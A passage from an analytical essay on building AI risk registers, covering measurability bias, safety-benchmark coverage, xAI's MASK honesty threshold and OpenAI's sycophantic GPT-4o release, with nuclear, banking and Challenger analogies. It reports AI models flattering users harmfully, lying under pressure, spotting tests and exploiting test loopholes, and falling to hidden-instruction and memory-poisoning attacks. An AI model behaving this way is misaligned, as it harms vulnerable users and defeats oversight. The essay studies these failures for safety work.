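While OpenAI was removing persuasion, others were adding the closely related risk of harmful manipulation. It is one of four systemic risks named in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that every signatory to the code's safety chapter must assess. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

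Google DeepMind followed in September, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for manipulation. DeepMind uses this term for a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company mitigates it. The new level applies to models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. DeepMind had already researched how to evaluate manipulation and said it would keep investing in ways to measure the risk, but it added the hazard without waiting for that work to finish. In April 2026 Flynn and colleagues updated the announcement to say that DeepMind was adding lower "tracked capability levels" in certain domains to spot less extreme risks sooner.

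In May 2026, OpenAI listed manipulation again, this time in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The newer document sets a much lower threshold for severity, which includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Manipulation would still be unlikely to meet that threshold, and is probably on the list because regulators specifically named it.

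The row for manipulation is fairly empty. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for the other three risks (cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control) and describes three tiers of increasing danger for each. It has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". That can't fully explain why the tiers are missing, because OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Nuclear risk has a similar gap. It belongs to the CBRN category, but the two upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI gives the same reason as it did in 2025.

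OpenAI says it treats manipulation differently because monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is plausible, since an influence operation is easier to recognise from the behaviour of many accounts than from one model's answers in a laboratory. But monitoring also produces evidence, so OpenAI could have stated what it counts, how often, and what result would make it act. The entry for manipulation includes none of this and gives no date for adding it.

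So a regulator can get a hazard onto a list just by naming it, but the row may still contain as little information as the hospital's "unknown, possibly high, monitor".

### The small leak at Three Mile Island

American nuclear regulators in the 1970s also had a hazard they could analyse unusually well. Licensing centred on the "large break", in which the biggest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor snaps in two. Engineers could calculate how hot the metal casing around the fuel would get before emergency water reached it, and from 1974 a federal rule capped that temperature at 2,200°F. Regulators assumed that a plant able to cope with the largest break could cope with smaller ones.

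This is more reasonable for pipes than for operators. A large break happens so fast that machines have to respond automatically, but a small leak can go on for hours, which gives operators time to misread it and do the wrong thing.

The Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in October 1975, looked at a far wider range of accidents. Rasmussen's team listed the events that could start one. They then followed each event through a branching diagram, with a branch for each safety system working and another for its failing. To estimate how often systems would fail, they combined failure records for parts such as pumps and valves with estimates of human error. They put the yearly chance of a large break at about 1 in 10,000 per reactor, and that of a break between half an inch and two inches wide at about 1 in 1,000. Suppose,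 for illustration, that emergency cooling fails 1% of the time after either:

Large break: 0.0001 × 0.01 = 1 meltdown per million reactor-years  
Small break: 0.001 × 0.01 = 10 meltdowns per million reactor-years

In the real calculation, which had many more branches, small leaks, human error and "transients" (disturbances such as the loss of a pump) also contributed more to the total risk than the large break did.

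In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis criticised the study for greatly understating the uncertainty in its figures. The panel also complained that the NRC had made too little use of the study's sound findings. Small leaks, transients and human error were important contributors to risk, but the agency did not give them matching priority in its research or regulation.

About six months after the Lewis report, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A control-room light showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the reactor core melted.

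President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. In October, it reported that focusing on large breaks had left too little study of slower, less dramatic accidents, which depend on what people do. It also noted that, by the Reactor Safety Study's own figures, an accident like this one should have been expected in the about 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run.

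Rough numbers can expose measurability bias, though people sometimes take the bias as an argument against numbers. In this case, a precise calculation of one accident had helped to skew attention, while rough figures for all the accidents pointed to the neglected ones. The figures were shaky, as the Lewis panel said, and Rasmussen's team had studied two other plants, neither of which had Three Mile Island's design. The team didn't predict this accident, but it did identify the important kinds of accident. For more than three years, that finding had too little effect on what regulators worked on.

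The arithmetic doesn't transfer easily to AI. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues against borrowing hardware techniques such as fault trees, which trace a breakdown back to the parts that could have caused it. These techniques rely on parts failing at random and at known rates, but software fails because of its design, and fails the same way whenever the same conditions recur. A risk team can still follow the same order of work, listing every way an accident could start before refining the estimate for any one of them.

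### How to build the list

The list should start from a taxonomy that someone outside the committee has drawn up, because a committee's own list will mostly contain what it already worries about. One published taxonomy divides AI risks into 24 domains. For each domain, someone should write either a hazard or a sentence on why the domain doesn't apply. Leaving a domain blank would give a later reviewer no reasoning to disagree with.

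A taxonomy won't produce the entries by itself. Khlaaf objects that general lists of harms don't show how a harm would arise in a particular system or how likely it is. She proposes borrowing a practice from self-driving car engineers, who define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the car is supposed to work properly. She argues that without such limits a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its safety.

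For the hospital, this means going through the places where people write, sign and read the letters. On a night shift, one junior doctor may sign drafts for patients they have never met. In the emergency department, a letter may go out before the last blood test comes back. A family doctor's practice may use its own AI model to summarise incoming letters, and that model may leave out a finding the hospital's model mentioned only briefly. This last hazard is a small-scale example of Kasirzadeh's point about combinations of models, and neither vendor would find it by testing its own product.

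At each of these places, the committee should ask what harm could follow if the tool worked exactly as designed. Khlaaf complains that AI developers equate safety with a system doing what it was intended to do, while safety engineers also look for harm the system causes in doing it. In her example, a self-driving car must get into the correct lane before a turn, but under a separate safety requirement it mustn't cross a lane boundary if that would force other drivers to brake, speed up or swerve sharply. Over-reliance is the same kind of hazard, since it grows when the drafts are as good as the hospital wanted.

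The committee should then ask outsiders. OpenAI says it draws on academics, independent specialists, an industry body and the US government when it assesses risks. The hospital's equivalents are the family doctors who receive the letters, the ward nurses, some patients, and perhaps a pharmacist from another hospital. They should write down their worries before they see the committee's list, because people who read a list first tend to comment on what is there. An hour with each is probably enough.

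The entry rule should have two conditions, plausibility and severity. A hazard is plausible if someone can write it as cause and effect without a step that the relevant experts consider impossible. The committee should set a severity floor that suits its own organisation and define it in words as well as money, such as "a patient dies or is permanently harmed, or a group of patients consistently gets worse care". Otherwise the rule will exclude harms without a price, as OpenAI's definition might exclude a stolen election. OpenAI's other three criteria are whether a harm is new, how fast it arrives and whether anyone can test for it. They are still useful as columns because they affect what to do about a harm, but none of them is a reason to leave it out.

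Finally, "no test exists" should be an entry in its own right, with an owner and a date. A blank cell could mean that nobody looked, that somebody looked and found nothing, or that the test is late. The hospital's new entry for over-reliance might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A doctor signing forty AI drafts a shift overlooks an omitted scan result, and a patient goes home with an untreated cancer |
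| Test status | No test exists (checked 1 March) |
| Owner of the gap | Deputy medical director |
| Due on 1 June | First comparison of fifty signed letters with patients' charts, or a written reason why it can't be done |
| If nothing arrives | The committee decides on the signing change without it |

OpenAI's research list lacks the last line, which stops a missing test from postponing a decision indefinitely and gives the owner of the gap a reason to produce something by June. The gap and the risk can have different owners. Measuring how often doctors miss omissions is a different job from preventing those misses, and someone accountable for a risk may not be eager to measure it.

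Listing hazards once isn't enough. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a continuing search for "unknown unknowns". A hospital can do this with fewer resources by listing hazards again whenever the tool reaches a new department or the vendor replaces the model.

### Keeping the list short enough to read

A generous entry rule can make the list so long that nobody reads it. If the hospital goes through 24 domains in four settings, it has 96 combinations to consider, of which perhaps 40 produce a hazard. At ten minutes each, reviewing those hazards would take the committee six hours and forty minutes, and by the third hour its members would be approving entries without scrutiny. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had grouped its risks partly to keep the set "relatively compact", which is reasonable for a company that has to test every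 category before each release.

Some of the 40 will be duplicates. Hazards with the same cause and remedy can share a row, so the night-shift and emergency-department versions of over-reliance can probably be merged, while the family doctor's summariser needs its own row. The severity floor will remove more. If the list is still too long, raising the floor for every hazard is better than asking for data, because a higher floor applies equally to tested and untested hazards.

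The committee also doesn't have to read everything the hospital records. One person can keep the full list, and the committee can review a dozen rows in two hours. But those dozen may be the rows with numbers in them, which would move the bias from the long list to the short one. To guard against this, the committee can draw three more rows at random from the full list for each meeting and ask whether they belong in the dozen. This adds only half an hour. With 28 rows outside the dozen and a meeting every month, an average row would come up a little more than once a year.

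The owner of each row should renew, merge or close it on its review date and give a reason in writing. If the vendor has removed the feature, that is a good reason to close the row, but a continued lack of data is not, because the hazard was originally listed without data.

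## Checking what the tests cover and whether scores track harm

A list of hazards is most useful alongside a list of tests. Some hazards will have no test. Others will have a test whose score can improve without making anyone safer, and these are harder to spot because the register's evidence column is filled in.

### What safety benchmarks cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well people already knew and understood the risks. Most of them, 170, test for familiar harms in predefined ways, such as using known tricks to get a model to drop its safeguards. Another 33 look for new forms of risk that researchers expect but don't fully understand. Five cover problems that specialists have documented but safety testers rarely check, such as a model getting worse when its inputs differ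 from its training data. Only two try to find risks that nobody had foreseen.

Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because a benchmark needs a scoring rule and nobody can write one for a harm they haven't thought of. The 170 tests are still useful, since familiar harms keep happening. For a risk register, how the benchmarks are scored is a bigger concern. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, and that only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. They coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as indicative.

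Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how well popular benchmarks cover the 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that the EU's code of practice lists for developers to assess. They compared a Google model's labels with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions, then had the model label all 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research, and only 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

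The 61.6% is an average of six shares, so a benchmark with 790 questions counts as much as one with 115,700. The labelling also exaggerates the attention to hallucination. Most of the exam questions in MMLU, the largest benchmark, counted as hallucination tests because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement.

The study's main weakness is its choice of benchmarks. All six are public, most test general knowledge or reasoning, and none is a developer's own test for dangerous capabilities. Finding no questions on self-replication in these benchmarks doesn't mean that nobody tests for it. OpenAI, for one, tests for AI self-improvement. Prandi and colleagues reply that they chose mostly benchmarks that developers cite in public, and that confidential tests aren't part of any public system of accountability. That is a fair point, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that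 a developer can't use these six benchmarks to show that it has assessed the risks in the code.

By May 2026 coverage looked much better, at least for agents, which are AI systems that can use tools and take actions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorted 40 benchmarks into ten risk categories. Nine of the categories were each the main focus of three to nine benchmarks. Autonomy and control had six, all from 2025 or 2026, including one with 86 tasks on self-replication. No benchmark focused mainly on the tenth category, robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords a request and whether one early mistake leads to many more.

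Measurability bias can leave gaps even in a category with plenty of benchmarks. The six benchmarks specifically on an agent's memory all concern attacks, such as planting false information in it. None tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it condenses its notes to save space, although Li and colleagues cite real incidents of this kind. Attacks are easy to score because they either work or fail, whereas forgetting takes longer to stage and has no obvious pass mark.

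### Building a hazard-by-test matrix

A committee can audit its own tests with a table that has a row for each hazard and a column for each test. A cell gets "yes" if the test is mainly meant to detect the hazard, "partly" if it would catch some cases, and "no" otherwise. The hospital might have four tests: its dose benchmark, the vendor's score on medical exam questions, the vendor's check for insulting language, and, starting in June, the monthly comparison of fifty signed letters with patients' charts.

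| Hazard | Dose benchmark | Exam questions | Insult check | Chart comparison (from June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes a wrong dose | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Doctor overlooks an omitted scan result | No | No | No | Yes |
| Emergency letter leaves before the last blood test | No | No | No | Partly |
| Family doctor's AI summary drops a finding | No | No | No | No |
| Letters give less weight to one group's pain | No | No | Partly | No |

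Coverage is the share of listed hazards that at least one test addresses. Before June, the hospital's coverage is one in five if only "yes" counts and two in five if "partly" counts too. From June, those figures rise to two in five and four in five. The committee should report the stricter figure because "partly" can mean very little. For instance, the insult check can't detect politely worded bias, and at the benchmark's error rate, fifty letters a month would contain a wrong dose only about once every five months.

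Counting loosely related questions can badly overstate what tests cover. Prandi and colleagues classed 88.2% of the questions they analysed as covering harmful manipulation, because they included questions on hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, about 0.3%, tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

Coverage is also easy to raise without testing anything new. Splitting "wrong dose" into one row for insulin and another for blood thinners adds a tested hazard to the register, and deleting the family doctor's summary removes an untested one. Together, these edits would raise the hospital's strict coverage before June from 20% to 40%. Whenever the committee reports the percentage, it should therefore also name the hazards that have no "yes".

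Two people should fill in the table separately and then discuss the cells where they differ. With a dozen hazards and four tests, each person has only 48 cells to fill in. In the agent review, one researcher assigned the marks and three AI models then looked for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the cells, but Li and colleagues warn that this probably overstates how reliable the marks are, since the models could see the marks already assigned.

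Each "yes" needs a note of the conditions in which it holds. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put the same harmful requests to a small open model in six languages. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 prompts in English, but 35 unsafe replies to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software translated the prompts and another model judged the replies, so the rate for any one language is unreliable. The English result is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%. Still, a hospital that has tested its letters only in English knows little about the ones it sends in other languages.

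Medicine made the same mistake with pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin, and the calibration was sound for those people. But a 2020 study by Sjoding and colleagues, cited by Gaikwad, found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

The note should also record which system the testers examined. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a safeguard may never have been tested with the permissions and components it has in deployment. The hospital's vendor may have tested the model alone, while the hospital has connected it to patients' records and given it different instructions.

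### From a score to an expected loss

The dose row has a "yes", so it is tempting to treat the rest of the row as solid. But 4 wrong doses in 1,000 letters don't by themselves give the 20% a year in the register. Suppose the hospital sends 20,000 letters a year:

20,000 × 0.004 = 80 wrong doses a year  
0.20 ÷ 80 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400

The register therefore assumes that about one wrong dose in 400 gets past the doctor, the pharmacist and the patient and does serious harm. The benchmark provides no evidence for that figure, and probably nobody wrote it down. If the true figure is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $400,000 a year instead of $100,000. The error rate is also uncertain, since the sample contained only four errors, and could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 in 1,000. Like the over-reliance row, the dose row relies on a judgement, but its judgement is hidden.

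How often the tested situation comes up in real use is another missing link. Yu and colleagues propose a simple adjustment for it:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model turns down, and prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the same category. The formula was applied to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions.

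| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.000011 | 11 |
| Hate | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 69 |
| Violence | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 | 11,500 |

The model refused more than 80% of the requests in every category, but the expected number of harmful replies varies between categories by a factor of about a thousand.

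These figures differ from the table in the paper's main text, which mistakenly swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content but leaves the prevalences in place. The table's inputs would give 0.0015 for violence and 0.009 for sexual content, but it lists 0.0115 and 0.0012. The paper's appendix has the refusal rates shown above, and the arithmetic works with those. The mistake makes violence look like the largest exposure, when it should be sexual content.

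The formula still omits severity. It counts a sexual story that an adult asked for and a reply that encourages someone to attempt suicide as one harmful reply each. Self-harm would rank first if the average harmful reply in that category did more than about a thousand times as much damage as the average one in the sexual category. That ratio isn't absurd, but the data don't show whether it's right. The formula also assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts, and that a product's users ask for the same things as the people in WildChat, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge isn't a representative sample.

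They add severity in a second example, which estimates what copyright claims might cost a chatbot with 1,000 daily users. GPT-4 Turbo gave in to 0.6% of test prompts that combined a known trick with a copyright-related request. The other inputs are the share of real queries that use such tricks (about 1%), the share of alleged infringements that lead to a lawsuit (0.2%), the number of queries a year and a typical court award:

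0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,600,000 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000 a year

Yu and colleagues round this to $10,000 and call it illustrative. They had no figure for how many of the tricks concern copyright, so the 1% covers tricks on any subject. The award figure is also a problem, because $31,591 is the average on a logarithmic scale. That is close to a typical award, but an expected loss should use the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards pull up. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with the spread the paper reports, the ordinary average is about thirteen times higher and the expected cost is around $175,000 a year. The estimate could therefore be off by a factor of ten even if the benchmark were perfect.

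Two models with the same score can also pose very different risks. A third example concerns American teenagers who turn to chatbots about their mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below a "good" standard 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from the GPT model was about fourteen times as large, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Their usage figures are rough, and the result isn't a count of actual injuries. But the hospital could use the same reasoning to compare a ward that sends ten letters a week with one that sends five hundred.

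### The gap between tests and use

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how useful or risky they are in practice. Tests can be too narrow, and test questions can end up in a model's training data. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

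Some developers now check whether models notice that they are being tested. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model voiced this awareness at a rate of 9% across the company's alignment audits. xAI adds that a model could also notice without mentioning it.

Realism matters even when a model doesn't suspect it is being tested. Of the 40 agent benchmarks in the May 2026 review, only five use live systems or isolated copies with real tools. Li and colleagues say that agents tend to behave unsafely more often in the more realistic benchmarks. In one benchmark with real tools, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of vulnerable tasks, while the failure rate was 23.9% in one where another AI model imitates the tools. The two benchmarks used different tasks and models, so realism may explain only part of the difference.

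A good result on one safety test may not predict a good result on another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent benchmarks. One used openly harmful requests, two hid an attacker's instructions in material the agent had to read, and one pressured agents to break rules to hit a target. The four rankings agreed no more than would be expected by chance. Grok 4.20 did worst on harmful requests and on rule-breaking, but best on one of the hidden-instruction tests. In that test, the attacks succeeded every time against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of the twelve models had a perfect score on the other hidden-instruction test, so it could barely separate them, which partly explains the overall lack of agreement. The reversals for individual models are harder to dismiss. If a vendor offers the hospital a "safety score", the committee should ask which benchmark it comes from and enter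 it only in the rows for risks that the benchmark tests.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

Some safety scores rise because models are becoming more capable overall. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' safety benchmark scores with the models' general ability and found that the two often rose together. They warned that developers can present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing". Prandi and colleagues cite the finding as a reason to doubt even benchmarks designed to measure safety.

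A score that follows general ability can still be accurate, since a more able model probably writes fewer wrong doses. But the committee can't use such a score to tell whether a particular safety measure worked. It is also a poor guide to hazards that get worse as models improve, such as over-reliance.

In 2025 Ren and colleagues published MASK, a benchmark designed to measure honesty separately from knowledge. The tester gives a model a reason to lie, asks about the same facts in a neutral setting to find out what it believes, and compares the answers. A model that is simply mistaken gives the same wrong answer both times and doesn't count as dishonest.

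A weak model can also look safe on agent benchmarks because it can't complete the harmful task or because it refuses everything. In the May 2026 review, 24 of the 40 benchmarks measured only safety, so they couldn't detect this. Li and colleagues want future benchmarks to report how useful the model is alongside how safe it is, and to report how closely the safety score follows general ability.

### xAI's honesty threshold

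In August 2025 xAI made MASK a condition for releasing models. Its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) covered two broad risks, malicious use and loss of control. The limit for loss of control was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong.

The choice had some logic, since loss-of-control scenarios are "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", as xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the December version of the policy, puts it, and a tendency to deceive could plausibly make many of them worse. But a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed, and xAI gave no reason for setting the threshold at half. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". This is probably too strong, since a model that lies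 readily under pressure is harder to supervise. Still, a good score would provide no evidence about whether a model could copy itself to another computer or would resist being switched off.

About a week after publishing the limit, xAI breached it by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company didn't directly acknowledge the breach and argued that the result wasn't a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant. That is a reasonable argument about lying to users in conversation, but a poor one about loss of control, because programming agents run code with little supervision. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) nevertheless concluded that the risk of loss of control was low. It also left out the test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or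 agree with them, which is the only other loss-of-control benchmark named in the December framework.

Changing a single setting could also move a model across the threshold. Microsoft's product page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a dishonesty rate of 0.47 for Grok 4 Fast when the model reasons before it answers and 0.63 when it doesn't.

xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 0.27 for Grok 4.20 in April 2026, down from 0.43 for Grok 4, and suggested that the model had become better at following instructions. But in tests where the operator's standing instructions encouraged misuse, the violation rate doubled from 16% to 32%, which xAI called a side effect of the same improvement. Anyone watching only the honesty score would have missed this increase. Some other measures improved along with honesty, such as the rate at which the model worked against xAI in simulated scenarios, which fell from 12%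 to 4%.

xAI has since dropped the threshold. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, names no benchmark for loss of control and sets no numerical limit, though xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) shows that it was still running MASK in August. Dropping the limit removed a poor proxy but also made the policy harder to check. Critics could show that Grok Code Fast 1 had broken the rule only because the rule contained a number. xAI would have done better to replace the limit with several narrower ones, each tied to a step in a specific scenario, and to state what they leave out.

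### Value-at-risk before 2008

Before the financial crisis, many banks relied on a proxy called value-at-risk, which estimates the most a portfolio could lose over a set period, excluding the worst outcomes. If a bank's one-day figure is $10 million at 99%, it expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. A board can easily compare this single number with a limit every morning, but even an accurate figure doesn't show how large the loss will be on one of those worst days.

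In April 2008 the Swiss bank UBS published a report to shareholders explaining its $18.7 billion write-down on American mortgage investments in 2007. Much of the loss came from "super senior" securities, slices of mortgage debt that would lose money only after other investors in the same pool had lost theirs. On many of them, UBS had bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses, because past prices suggested that losses wouldn't exceed that. Its risk system treated these holdings as fully protected, so they added nothing to value-at-risk and didn't count toward the traders' limit. Even the unprotected ones added little to value-at-risk, because the system relied on five years of stable prices for securities with the top credit rating.

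The traders could therefore keep buying without raising the value-at-risk estimate. In a hazard-by-test matrix, the cell for mortgage losses would have been wrongly marked "yes". Value-at-risk has one advantage over a loss-of-control score, because a bank can count the days on which its losses exceed the estimate and discover fairly soon that the estimate is wrong. An AI developer can't wait for catastrophes to check its score in the same way.

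### Signs that a proxy has replaced its risk

Under Goodhart's law, a score becomes unreliable once people try to improve it. A committee can also gradually stop discussing a harm and consider only its proxy, even when nobody is trying to improve the score. The cases above suggest some signs to look for.

| Sign | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| People explain away a failed test but would have accepted a pass | Grok Code Fast 1 | Write down before the test what each result would change |
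| An activity grows and the score doesn't move | UBS's mortgage holdings | Find the assumption that sets its contribution to zero |
| The score improves with each new model, without any safety work | Benchmarks that follow general ability | Compare models of similar ability |
| A change of setting moves the result across the limit | Grok 4 Fast | Test the settings that people will use |
| Nobody can explain the limit in terms of harm | A dishonesty rate of one in two | Start from the harm the organisation would accept and work back to a score |

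Another warning sign is a rise in complaints while the score holds steady, as happened when OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. If meeting minutes show that the committee cited "4 in 1,000" in each of its last three discussions of the dose row but never mentioned a patient, it may have started managing the benchmark score rather than the risk to patients.

The most direct check is to compare the score with what happens in use. The dose benchmark implies about 80 wrong doses a year in the drafts. Suppose pharmacists and family doctors report only ten. Either the hospital's doctors correct most of the errors before they sign, or most errors go out and nobody reports them. A pharmacist could find out by checking 2,000 signed letters, which would take about 67 hours at two minutes each. The sample should contain almost no wrong doses if the doctors correct nearly everything,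 and about eight if they correct nothing. Finding about eight would give the hospital its first real evidence that its doctors over-rely on the drafts.

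## Deciding when expert warnings and good test scores conflict

A committee that knows the limits of its tests still has to decide what to do when the scores are good but someone who knows the system is uneasy. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It relied on the scores and released the update, then withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o release

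OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains the decision in unusual detail. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI traces this partly to training, which rewards responses that score well on several signals, such as correctness and whether users like them. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

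Several kinds of check stood between the update and the public:

| Check | What it measures | How sycophancy could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (tests on fixed datasets) | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | The datasets weren't broad or deep enough to catch it |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Most people who receive flattery aren't malicious |
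| A/B test (a trial with a small share of users) | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | People often like flattery |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model comes across in conversation | Testers can notice it but have no score to report |

OpenAI had no release test that tracked sycophancy. It had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The offline results were generally good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

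Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warnings were. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a clearer warning. It reports that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought the update was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if that discussion happened outside the hands-on testing. The difference matters because a warning that the model flatters people is much easier to test than a warning that it feels off.

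OpenAI recalls asking itself whether to withhold the update, despite the positive results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". That wording makes the answer almost inevitable, since it presents the scores as evidence and the testers' judgement as something less. A more useful question was whether the scores would have looked any different if the testers were right. They probably wouldn't have, because the offline tests barely measured the problem and the user trial counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just used to train the model. A flattering model and a helpful one would both do well in that trial.

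Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the trial were also more likely to come back every day, but this too is ambiguous. OpenAI and MIT had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those with the worst mental and social outcomes tended to be the heaviest users. This may be because lonely people use it more, but the result is still a good reason not to treat extra use as proof of benefit.

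OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, so staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies users reported. One person wrote about stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

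The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose that update's gains in maths, science and coding. So even in fixing the problem, OpenAI put measured improvements ahead of a fault that nobody was measuring. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Those cases can't all be due to an update that lasted four days, and news reports can't establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

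### What OpenAI promised

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on proxies or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing.

The promise of new tests is the easier one to check. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, included results for sycophancy, and in October the company said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. The director of a Stanford laboratory that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o told the *Times* that the newer model was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. When Georgetown Law looked at OpenAI's fixes in July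 2025, the company had published only high-level summaries of them and hadn't arranged for independent verification.

A sycophancy test covers one known fault, while OpenAI's promise about qualitative signals is meant for the next fault that has no test. The best evidence that OpenAI keeps this promise would be a launch it held back because testers were uneasy, even though the scores were good. Companies have little reason to announce such a decision, and even less to announce that they overruled a warning. If OpenAI published a yearly count of both, outsiders could judge whether it keeps the promise.

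Commercial pressure makes the promise harder to keep. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A manager with that target will find a good user trial more persuasive than a tester's unease.

### The night before the Challenger launch

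NASA and one of its contractors had a similar argument on 27 January 1986, with much more at stake. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, expected a temperature of about 26°F at the next morning's launch. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster, and cold rubber is stiffer and slower to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using cold O-rings to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest launch so far, when the O-rings were at 53°F, hot gas had blown past some of the seals and left soot. The engineers recommended not launching below 53°F.

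Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident about the conference call that followed. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't. "I had no data to quantify it," he testified. He could say only that the conditions were "away from goodness" compared with past flights. In an account on the Online Ethics Center website, he recalls that NASA asked him several times, and that he had been trying to get more data since October.

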